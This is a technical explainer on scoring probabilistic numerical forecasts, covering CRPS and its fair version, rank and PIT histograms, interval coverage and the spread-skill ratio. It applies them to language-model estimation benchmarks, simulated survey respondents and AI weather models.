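Marking answers right or wrong works badly for estimates. If the average salary in some job is $80,000, a guess of $79,000 is nearly right, but an evaluator who groups identical answers and checks the largest group would count it as wrong, just like a guess of $8,000. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead measures how far a whole distribution of estimates is from the observed number, so lower scores are better.

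### Two ways to write the score

CRPS extends the Brier score from one event to many. Take any threshold, such as 12°C, and ask whether tomorrow's temperature will be at or below it. The forecast distribution gives this event a probability, so it has a Brier score, and CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

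Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}$ is 1 when $z$ is at or above the observation $y$ and 0 otherwise.

An equivalent formula is easier to use with samples. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

For an ensemble, this is the mean distance from the members to the observation, minus half the mean distance between members. The subtraction makes it worthwhile to be honest about uncertainty. If only the distance to the observation counted, a forecaster would do best by putting every member on a single middle value. (Kernel scores generalize the formula to text and other outputs by using other measures of distance.)

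Suppose that two ensembles of three members forecast tomorrow's temperature, and it turns out to be 14°C.

| Ensemble | Mean distance from 14 | Half the mean distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11 | 4 | 0.44 | 3.56 |
| 6, 10, 14 | 4 | 1.78 | 2.22 |

Both ensembles have a mean of 10, and their members are equally far from 14 on average, but the wider one scores better because its range includes 14. The integral gives the same result. For the narrow ensemble, thresholds between 9 and 10 contribute $(1/3)^2$, and those between 10 and 11 contribute $(2/3)^2$. Thresholds between 11 and 14 add 3, because the ensemble gives a 100% probability that the temperature will be below them, and it wasn't. If the temperature had been 10, the narrow ensemble would have scored better, with 0.22 against 0.89.

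### A fair version for small ensembles

In the table, the mean distance between members covers nine pairs, and three of them compare a member with itself. These zeros make the ensemble look less spread out than the distribution it came from. In general, if $M$ members are independent draws from $F$, their expected CRPS is higher than that of $F$ itself by

$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

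The ordinary CRPS formula raises a perfectly calibrated forecast's expected score by a third with three ensemble members and by 2% with 50. Because this penalty grows with the ensemble's spread, the formula rewards small ensembles for being overconfident. With only one member, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a model gets its best expected score by giving its median guess, however unsure it is.

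The fair CRPS leaves out the pairs that compare a member with itself:

$$\mathrm{fCRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x_m-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m\ne l}|x_m-x_l|$$

This lowers the narrow ensemble's score from 3.56 to 3.33 and the wide one's from 2.22 to 1.33. The correction is valid if the members are independent draws from the same distribution, according to *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026). A language model's samples meet this condition when each comes from a separate call with the same prompt and settings, but not when the model writes them all in one response, because each number can then depend on the ones before it. The ordinary version is still the right choice when the ensemble itself is the forecast, for example if an app shows users exactly three estimates.

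The fair score also has a flaw, which *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes. If all members but one equal the observation, the ensemble gets a perfect score of zero, whatever the value of the remaining member. For example, an ensemble of 14, 14 and 1,000 scores zero when the temperature is 14. Developers who train weather models on the fair score can avoid this by adding a small proportion of the ordinary CRPS.

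### What a single threshold misses

Scoring a forecast at every threshold instead of one can reverse a ranking of models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had language models forecast simulated games of FreeCiv, an empire-building strategy game. Some questions were about a threshold, such as whether the Romans' treasury would grow between two turns. Others asked for the amount, which models gave as five percentiles. At the longest horizon, more capable models had better Brier scores on the threshold questions (a rank correlation of 0.45) but worse CRPS on the amounts (−0.42).

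The difference came from the upper tail. When growth was accelerating, more capable models raised their high estimates to follow the trend, and they missed by enormous amounts when the growth stopped. The same happened with simulated epidemics, but not with series that grew linearly before a similar drop. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, giving median forecasts about seven million times too high. A Brier score for whether prices will exceed today's level would be about the same for that forecast and a sensible one, since both put the probability near 100%.

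### OpenEstimate

No model can have memorized the future of a simulated game, but most published statistics about the real world are in the training data, so it is harder to test real-world knowledge without testing memory. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics that probably nobody had published. Each is an average over the records in a dataset that meet up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The benchmark has 178 statistics from three datasets: 43 about jobs from Glassdoor, 61 about company finance from PitchBook and 74 about health from NHANES, a US government survey.

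Models answered by choosing a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and giving its parameters. For an average wage, a model might give a normal distribution with a mean of $30 and a standard deviation of $4. The prompt specified that the spread should express uncertainty about the average, which is much smaller than the variation between individual people or companies.

For comparison, Renda and colleagues used a baseline that uses only five random records from the relevant group, such as five job postings. They updated a nearly flat distribution on the five records and averaged the resulting CRPS over many draws. The CRPS ratio is the model's score divided by the baseline's, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

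| Model | PitchBook | NHANES | Glassdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

Only one of these ratios is below 1, and by very little. Llama 3.1 8B did far worse, with a ratio of 19.17 on NHANES, but it had misread the units.

The ratios near 1 for PitchBook probably reflect the baseline more than the models, because company funding varies so much that a few records reveal little about the average. On PitchBook, o4-mini's central estimate was closer to the truth than the baseline's about half of the time, whether the baseline had five records or 30. On Glassdoor, it was closer 37% of the time against five records and 9% of the time against 30. The ratio also divides one average CRPS by another, and CRPS is in the units of the quantity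 being estimated, so an average cholesterol level in the hundreds affects the ratio much more than a proportion between 0 and 1.

The stated distributions were still useful as a starting point. When Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distribution on five records, the result beat the five records alone about 70% of the time in all three domains.

They also checked calibration more directly. If a model is calibrated, the true value should fall in each quarter of its stated distribution 25% of the time. Rank histograms apply the same kind of check to ensembles. For every model family, the true value fell in the lowest quarter too often, so the models systematically overestimated. On PitchBook it also fell in the highest quarter too often, so the distributions were too narrow. Even the best models needed three standard deviations on either side of the mean to cover 80% of the PitchBook values,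 whereas a calibrated normal distribution needs about 1.3. The models were also overconfident on NHANES, but underconfident on Glassdoor.

Within each model's answers, wider distributions went with larger errors on NHANES but not consistently on the other two datasets, so a wide distribution was not a dependable sign of a large error. Changing the temperature, the reasoning effort, the system prompt or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

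### A good score with bad calibration

Renda and colleagues present CRPS as their measure of calibration, but it can't play that role alone because it also rewards sharpness. Suppose that a model's errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, and that it always states a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its expected CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}{\pi}}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

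A calibrated model with $s=\sigma=10$ scores 5.64. A more accurate but very overconfident model, with $s=8$ and $\sigma=2$, scores slightly better at 5.45, although its 90% intervals contain the truth only 32% of the time. CRPS does penalize the overconfidence, since the second model would score 4.51 if it stated its uncertainty correctly, but a reader can't tell from the two models' scores alone which one is calibrated.

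So an evaluator should report a calibration check alongside CRPS. The simplest is coverage, the share of true values that fall within the stated intervals. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 400 questions, half of them from Glassdoor and NHANES. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. On NHANES, a health survey, the models tended to guess too low, so the overestimation in OpenEstimate may be specific to its questions.

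Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the coverage with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to determine how far to widen the intervals. If 95% of the errors on those questions are smaller than three interval widths, each new interval extends three widths on either side of the estimate. This works only if the new questions resemble the ones with known answers.

Coverage has the opposite weakness, since a model can reach 100% by giving very wide intervals. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore pairs it with the interval score, a proper scoring rule. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss the truth with probability $\alpha$, the score is the width $u-l$, plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the truth falls outside. The score is computed on the logarithms of the values so that questions with large numbers don't dominate. On 1,000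 questions about numbers in the news, none of the 11 models reached 90% coverage with its 90% intervals. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with 79.1%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 had nearly equal coverage (75.3% and 74.6%), but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score.

### Stated distributions and sampled numbers

These tests all score the uncertainty that a model writes down. If a developer instead asks the model for a single number 50 times, the answers form an ensemble whose spread could be quite different from the written uncertainty.

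*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) has the closest comparison. Its questions are about rough magnitudes, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answers are powers of ten. GPT-4o mini first gave intervals in the usual way. The researchers then told it to answer with only an integer, recorded the probabilities it gave to different integers, and collected the most probable integers until their probabilities added up to the target.

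| Target coverage | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage using token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The coverage of the model's stated intervals hardly changed with the target, while sets built from its token probabilities came much closer to the target coverage. At the 90% target, however, those sets had a worse interval score than the stated intervals (33.3 against 27.9), and they scored better only at higher targets. The experiment also tested only one small model from 2024, which could reason briefly before stating an interval but not before giving an integer. Epstein and colleagues also proposed building intervals from repeated samples but did not run that experiment because of its cost.

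Other researchers give the model a distribution in the prompt and ask it to draw from it. In these tests, the model's description of the distribution is usually more accurate than its samples. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models drew people's heights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the samples had standard deviations of only about 1 to 6 cm, which a meteorologist would call severely underdispersed.

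Training can narrow this gap. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, worked with a small Qwen model that gave heads a probability of 68% when the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. They drew 64 samples per prompt and rewarded each according to

$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i)-\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of the sample's outcome and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other samples. A sample thus earns a positive reward if its outcome is too rare in the group. After about an hour of training on one GPU, the probability of heads fell to 4%, which is still eight times too high. On types of distribution that were not in the training set, the error fell by 36%.

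Models' failures to imitate a coin give a reason to distrust the spread of their sampled numbers, because some of that spread may come from habit. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on picking a random number, and in every pair the choices became less uniform after tuning. The most common choices included 7 for the range 1 to 10 and 42 for 1 to 100. If sampled estimates cluster around a number the model tends to pick, the narrow spread could be mistaken for confidence. The coin failures don't imply that a model's guesses about salaries have the wrong spread, though, because the prompt supplies the distribution in the coin experiments, whereas in OpenEstimate the model has to work out how much it knows.

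Nobody seems to have run the direct test, which would use CRPS to score both a model's stated distributions and its repeated numerical answers to the same factual questions. The evaluator would use the integral form for the stated distributions and the fair version for the repeated answers. The results would depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. A model asked for its best estimate can reasonably give the same number every time, even if it is very unsure, so its answers would have no spread and their CRPS would equal the absolute error. Asking for "one plausible value" makes the answers more comparable to an ensemble, but it also requires random sampling, which models do badly.

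### CRPS from digit probabilities

An evaluator with access to a model's token probabilities can compute the distribution of its numerical answers without sampling. In November 2026, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, showed how to do this efficiently. The model writes every number with the same number of digits, starting with the largest place value, so 7 becomes 07 on a two-digit scale. To be no higher than 14, a number must either start with 0, or start with 1 and continue with a digit from 0 to 4. If the model gives a first digit of 0 a probability of 60%, a first digit of 1 a probability of 30%, and a second digit of 4 or less after that 1 a probability of 50%, then

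$$F(14)=0.6+0.3\times 0.5=0.75$$

Longer numbers work the same way, with one more term for each digit. The software feeds the threshold's own digits to the model and reads all the probabilities it needs in a single pass. On a scale with values $v_0<v_1<\dots<v_{N-1}$, the CRPS integral becomes a sum:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sum_{k=0}^{N-2}(v_{k+1}-v_k)\big(F(v_k)-\mathbf{1}\{v_k\ge y\}\big)^2$$

The result has no sampling noise, so it needs no correction for a small ensemble. For training, Yan and colleagues estimate the sum from two of the 9,999 thresholds, chosen at random. The estimate is correct on average.

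Training on CRPS had no advantage in their test. A small Qwen model trained in the ordinary way, to predict the digits of the correct number, averaged a CRPS of 0.2165 on new cases, against 0.2197 for one trained on CRPS itself. The method was more useful when the observations were incomplete. In a dataset of program running times, the researchers cut off 45% of the training examples at a time limit, so the model learned only that those programs took longer than the limit. Training on the total probability of all running times above the limit gave a CRPS 6.8% lower than discarding those examples did.

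These models were fine-tuned for narrow tasks, and the method would be harder to apply to a commercial chatbot. Many companies don't reveal enough token probabilities, and an evaluator would have to force the answer into a fixed number of digits, which may change it. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) avoids using digit probabilities by training a small additional model to estimate the percentiles of the sampled numbers from the language model's internal states, but outsiders can't see those either. If the chatbot reasons before answering, the digit probabilities also depend on its chain of thought. The evaluator would then have to sample many chains of thought and average the resulting distributions, which brings back much of the computation that sampling requires.

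## Simulated people checked with rank histograms

Companies and researchers now use language models to stand in for survey respondents, shoppers and experiment participants. Samples from a prompt such as "Answer as a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio" should vary, because real nurses would give different answers. The observation is one real person's response. CRPS can score the samples against it, but the score alone doesn't show whether they are too similar, too varied or shifted in one direction. Meteorologists use rank histograms to tell these faults apart.

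### Building the histogram

UCAR's *Ensembles Lessons*, a training course for weather forecasters, builds a rank histogram from temperature forecasts with ten members. The ten values, sorted from lowest to highest, divide the temperature scale into 11 bins: one below the lowest member, nine between neighboring members and one above the highest. The forecaster finds the bin that contains the observed temperature, adds one to its count, and repeats this for many places and days.

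If a ten-member ensemble is calibrated, the observation behaves like an eleventh draw from the same distribution. It is equally likely to take any of the 11 ranks from lowest to highest, so each bin should receive 1/11 of the observations, or about 9%. The observation should fall outside the ensemble's range, in the lowest or highest bin, 2/11 of the time, or about 18%. With $M$ members, each bin's share is $1/(M+1)$. An evaluator who expects ten samples to cover nearly every real person's answer will wrongly call a calibrated model overconfident.

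| Shape | Where the observations fall | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| U | Too often at or beyond the ends of the ensemble | Too little spread |
| Dome | Too often in the middle | Too much spread |
| Rising to the right | Too often above most members | Members too low |
| Falling to the right | Too often below most members | Members too high |

With 110 people and 11 bins, a calibrated model averages ten people per bin, and chance typically moves each count by about three. Merging neighboring bins makes histograms from small studies easier to read.

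When the forecast is a full distribution $F$, the equivalent of the rank is the probability integral transform (PIT), $F(y)$, which is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the observation $y$. For a calibrated forecaster, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the observation falls below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. OpenEstimate's check on quarters of the distribution was in effect a PIT histogram with four bins. In *TORNADO* (2026), two methods of forecasting a simulated fluid had similar calibration errors, but one had a domed PIT histogram and the other a U-shaped one, so they needed opposite corrections.

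People often give answers such as "4 out of 5", which tie with many of the samples. The usual solution is to place the observation at random among the samples equal to it:

$$\text{rank} = 1 + \#\{x_i < y\} + W$$

where $W$ is a random whole number from 0 to the number of ties. If ten samples contain two 3s, six 4s and two 5s, and the person answers 4, the rank is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 9. The randomized PIT does the same for a distribution over whole numbers. If the forecast gives a 50% chance of fewer than three sales and a 20% chance of exactly three, an observation of three sales becomes a random number between 0.5 and 0.7.

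Random tie-breaking keeps a calibrated model's histogram flat, but it can also make a bad model look better than it is. Suppose that all ten samples are "yes" and that 90% of real people say yes. Tie-breaking spreads that 90% evenly over the 11 bins, and the other 10% all land in one end bin, so that bin holds about 18% of the observations and the others hold about 8% each. This looks like a modest bias, although the simulated people don't vary at all.

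### A virtual population of shoppers

In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Huang and Wang (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to forecast daily sales of 100 kinds of trousers in H&M's online shop. They grouped past customers by age, purchase frequency, usual price and favorite category, and turned the 50 largest groups into personas. They gave the model each product's description and photograph, and asked how likely each persona was to buy it at various prices. For a persona of a frequent trouser buyer aged 25 to 34, the model estimated a 95% chance of buying a pair of jeans at $11.99 and a 64% chance at $19.99.

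Real visitors to a product page buy far less often than that, so Huang and Wang fitted the personas to real sales. They gave each persona a weight and added a dummy persona who never buys. If $N$ customers see the product and their weighted average purchase probability is $q$, sales follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. A corrected version also adjusts each stated probability $p$ to a new value $p'$:

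$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fitted number $a$ shifts all the probabilities up or down, and $b$ makes them more or less extreme.

They fitted the models on 60 products, tested them on the other 40, and averaged the results over ten random splits. One baseline replaced GPT-5-mini's probabilities with a formula based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the product and the persona. Another ignored the personas and used a normal distribution. The data left out days without sales, so every forecast was conditional on at least one sale.

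| Forecast | CRPS | PIT distance | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini personas | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5-mini personas, corrected | 0.94 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| Embeddings | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.86 |
| Normal distribution | 1.19 | 0.43 | 1.86 |

The normal distribution predicted average sales about as well as most of the alternatives, but did clearly worse on both measures of the whole distribution. GPT-5-mini's probabilities did better than the embeddings only after the correction, and by only about 5% on CRPS.

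The PIT distance is the largest gap between the observed cumulative share of randomized PIT values and the share expected if they were evenly spread. The distance of 0.30 here is large. It could mean, for example, that half of the observations fell below the forecast's 20th percentile. With roughly 4,700 test observations in each split, chance would account for only about 0.02 if the observations were independent. Huang and Wang describe the simulator as reasonably well aligned with the data, which is more favorable than this result supports.

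A single distance also doesn't show whether a histogram is U-shaped or sloped. One plausible cause of the poor fit is the assumption that customers decide independently. A promotion or a cold week affects many customers at once, which would make sales vary more than a binomial distribution allows. GPT-5-mini gave only probabilities, so the spread came largely from the binomial formula. The study therefore tests the whole forecasting system and shows little about how the model's own samples vary.

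### Words beginning with F

In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) tested variation among samples more directly. In the phonemic fluency task, people have one minute to name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. The researchers had recordings of 106 native English speakers doing this with the letter F. They prompted 34 models, in 45 configurations, to play each participant in a separate call.

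The prompt gave the participant's age, education and number of correct words. The researchers included the number because models in pilot tests wrote far too many words. As a result, the experiment doesn't test whether models can predict how list lengths vary. Even with the number in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 missed it by 35 words on average. The researchers limited the main comparison to the 21 configurations that never missed by more than five words and whose average error was within 10% of the human mean.

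| Participants | Different words across all lists | Words on only one list |
|---|---|---|
| 106 people | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 158 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 62 | 8 |

Every group produced about 1,790 words in total, but no model used half as many different words as the people did. Newer models were not reliably more varied. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet used 110 different words, about half as many as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

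Mixing models didn't solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues built 1,000 mixed groups by choosing, for each participant, a list from a random model. These groups averaged 179 different words, and the most varied had 214, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone, because the models' vocabularies overlapped too much. For an average pair of models, 74% of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one.

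The study measured diversity with word counts, ratios based on them, the rate at which word frequencies fall off, and networks of words that tend to appear together. It didn't use rank histograms, PIT or CRPS, but its result still amounts to underdispersion, though for the group as a whole.

Newer models also share many of their errors. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim et al., 2026) used 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. In the paper, a model is worth $r$ respondents if its mean squared error equals that of a random sample of $r$ people. On 961 questions, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. If their errors had been unrelated, the 16 together would have been worth 207, but the best combination was worth only 25. Giving a model real answers helped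 more than combining models. On a set of weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents alone and about 50 when its prompt included real results for half of the survey's other questions.

All but three of the models stated the shares directly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found on nine tasks that this tends to be more accurate than simulating people one at a time for general-purpose models, though models trained on human behavior tended to do better with simulation. Narrow samples are one reason simulation can fail. In one of the business experiments in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the main problem with LLaMA-70B's responses was that they clustered too tightly, and the error in their average mattered less. Ranking real responses among such samples would produce a U-shaped histogram.

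### Turning text into a number

A rank histogram needs outcomes that can be sorted, and there is no natural way to rank one list of words above another. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) discusses how meteorologists solve this problem for whole weather maps. They use a pre-rank function to turn each outcome into a number, then rank the numbers. For a map of wind speeds, the number might be the average speed or the variation across the map. For text, it could be the length, a sentiment score or the average rarity of the words.

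Almost any function can be used to score the lists. If nobody could tell the real person's list from the simulated ones, their rarity scores would be indistinguishable too, and the histogram would be flat. So a histogram that is clearly not flat is evidence of miscalibration, whichever function is used. But a flat histogram only supports calibration for the feature that the function measures. For example, if a model wrote complaints of realistic length that were all about the same problem, a histogram of lengths would not reveal the repetition.

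The choice matters a lot for the fluency lists. A model might reuse the same 60 words in different combinations, and the average rarity of its lists might still vary about as much as it does for people's lists. A histogram of rarity could then be flat even though the group's vocabulary is far too small. Allen and colleagues also allow functions that compare each outcome with the others in the set, so an evaluator could score each list by the average number of words it shares with the other lists. If the simulated lists share 12 words with each other but only 5 with the real person's list, the real list will almost always rank lowest, and the histogram will have a clear peak at the lowest rank.

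Checking survey questions one at a time misses how a person's answers relate to each other. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models play people with given demographics and answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one, took the 95th percentile of those distances, and divided it by the 95th percentile of the distances between real respondents and their nearest real neighbors. A second sample of real people would give a ratio of about 1.

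| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn independently from real answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also matches correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

A statistical model that draws each answer independently produces respondents with no coherent views, yet it beat all six language models. It had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they tested it on. They then adjusted the language models' answers to match the real distribution for every question. The language models' scores on the World Values Survey improved to between 1.13 and 1.15, still worse than the statistical model's. Checking each question separately would have found little wrong with the adjusted answers.

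### Flat histograms from unreliable ensembles

Opposite errors can also cancel. Suppose that a model exaggerates the differences between political parties when it simulates support for a tax cut on a scale from 0 to 100. Simulated Republicans are too enthusiastic, so real Republicans tend to rank low among them, and real Democrats tend to rank high among simulated Democrats. To make this exact, let each real Republican's answer behave like the lower of two draws from the model, and each real Democrat's like the higher of two. With three samples per person, there are four bins:

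| Real respondents | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Democrats | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Equal numbers of both | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The real Republican accounts for two of the five draws and the samples for the other three, so the lowest draw is one of the Republican's two 2/5 of the time, or 40%. The combined histogram is exactly flat because tossing a coin to choose the lower or higher of two draws is the same as making one ordinary draw. Adding more samples or respondents would not expose the problem.

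Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned meteorologists that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms, and that a U shape can come from biases that differ between situations. The party example can also produce a U. If the model had exactly the right spread within each party but missed by 1.5 standard deviations in opposite directions, the two end bins would hold about 73% of the observations instead of 50%, and increasing the spread would be the wrong remedy.

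The standard precaution is to draw separate histograms for groups that might have different biases. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) does this for mountains and plains. For simulated people, the groups could be political parties, age groups or countries, although each histogram would then have fewer observations.

Errors can also cancel out across groups of forecasts that are harder to identify. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, simulated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each, in which every member varied twice as much around the long-run average as the real weather did. When the ensemble predicted unusual weather, the truth tended to lie among its least extreme members. Other days balanced this out, so the histogram was flat, and the average spread also matched the average error.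 A reliability diagram revealed the fault, because the ensemble gave far too high a probability of exceeding a threshold that the real weather exceeds only 5% of the time. They found a similar pattern in Canada's operational five-day temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States, after subtracting the average bias.

In another of their simulations, exaggerated forecasts produced a U-shaped histogram. Halving every member's distance from the long-run average fixed the forecasts and also halved their spread. Adding random noise, a common response to a U shape, flattened the histogram but worsened the exaggeration. A language model that exaggerates its personas could have the same problem, and raising the temperature would then be like adding noise.

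### Coverage in AI weather models

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, June 2026) found a related problem in leading weather models. The study tested Google DeepMind's GenCast, Google Research's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, which was trained on a score based on CRPS. Evaluations with CRPS, rank histograms and the spread-skill ratio, which compares spread with error, had suggested that such models are well calibrated.

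Asch and colleagues instead measured coverage separately at each point on the globe, for temperature and rainfall forecasts from 2022 to 2024. The 90% intervals for forecasts five days ahead were mostly too narrow. The failures were also regional, which a global average can hide. Temperature intervals had poor coverage over the Andes and India for GenCast, and over central Africa for AIFS-ENS.

The researchers corrected the intervals with a version of conformal prediction that adjusts as observations arrive. The simplest version extends the interval by an amount $c$ on each side. After a miss, $c$ grows by $0.9\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and after a hit it shrinks by $0.1\eta$. The changes balance when one interval in ten misses. Average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days. CRPS hardly changed, so the problem had been hard to detect from that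 score.

Part of the shortfall may come from ensemble size. AIFS-ENS had 25 members in this test, and the researchers estimated the 5th and 95th percentiles by interpolating between members. With the most common interpolation rule, the estimated 5th percentile lies between the second and third lowest members. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, an average of 2/26 and 3/26 of the true distribution lies below these two members. The same effect occurs at the upper end, so the nominal 90% interval would cover only about 83% of observations. A rank histogram allows for ensemble size, so it could be flat for the same ensemble even though more than 10% of observations would fall outside the interval.

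Coverage was worse on extreme days, when the observed value was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration, because even a good forecast misses more often on days selected for their surprising outcomes. A forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution is calibrated, but their 90% interval ends at the 95th percentile, so it misses all of these days. An evaluator who checked simulated people only against respondents with unusual opinions would have the same problem. Grouping respondents by information in the prompt, such as age or party, avoids this problem.

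## Disagreement among answers as a sign of error

If a language model gives three different answers to a question that has one correct answer, at least two of them are wrong. Disagreement among samples can therefore be a sign of error even without an answer key. Forecasters use an ensemble's spread in the same way before they can observe the weather. For this to work, errors have to be larger when the spread is larger. To use the spread as an estimate of the error, the two also have to be about the same size.

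### Why spread should match error

In a calibrated ensemble, the observation $y$ behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the $M$ members. Let that distribution have variance $\sigma^2$. Forecasters often use the ensemble mean $\bar{x}$ as their single best forecast, and its error has two sources. The observation differs from the center of the distribution, which contributes $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error. The mean of a limited number of members also misses the center, which contributes $\sigma^2/M$. Together,

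$$\mathbb{E}(y-\bar{x})^2=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}=\frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

The members' sample variance estimates $\sigma^2$ without bias if it divides by $M-1$:

$$s^2=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(x_m-\bar{x})^2$$

So the root mean squared error of the ensemble mean should equal the spread times $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}$. This derivation treats the draws as independent. Dirkson and Buehner credit Fortin and colleagues (2014) with a proof that needs only exchangeability, meaning that swapping the observation with any member leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

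The spread-skill ratio divides the corrected spread by the error. For 10 members with a spread of 4°C and an error of 8°C, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{11/10}\times 4}{8}\approx 0.52$$

A calibrated ensemble with this spread would have an error of about 4.2°C, so this one is underdispersed if its forecasts have no average bias.

The formula assumes that the variance is calculated by dividing by $M-1$. Some software divides by $M$ instead, and the correction inside the square root then becomes $(M+1)/(M-1)$. Keeping the original correction in that case makes the ratio about 5% too low with 10 members and 18% too low with three. Evaluators should also average the variances over many cases before taking the square root. If the standard deviation is 1°C on one day and 7°C on another, the correct value for the formula is 5°C, not the 4°C obtained by averaging the standard deviations.

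### What the ratio can hide

An ensemble with the right spread but a constant bias of 6.8°C would also have an error of 8°C and a ratio of 0.52. Subtracting the bias would fix it completely, so widening the ensemble would be the wrong remedy. *Lost in Latent Space* (Rozet, Ohana and colleagues, 2025), which used the ratio to test AI simulations of fluids, attributes a value below 1 to either bias or underdispersion. Errors in the observations lower the ratio too. If the thermometer's own error has a standard deviation of 3°C, subtracting its variance from the squared error raises the ratio from 0.52 to 0.57.

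A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that an ensemble is calibrated, even without bias. Let $\sigma_x^2$ be the variance of a single member over many days, $\sigma_y^2$ the variance of the weather, $c_{xx}$ the covariance between two members and $c_{xy}$ the covariance between a member and the weather. The corrected squared spread minus the squared error is then, on average,

$$(\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2)-2\,(c_{xx}-c_{xy})$$

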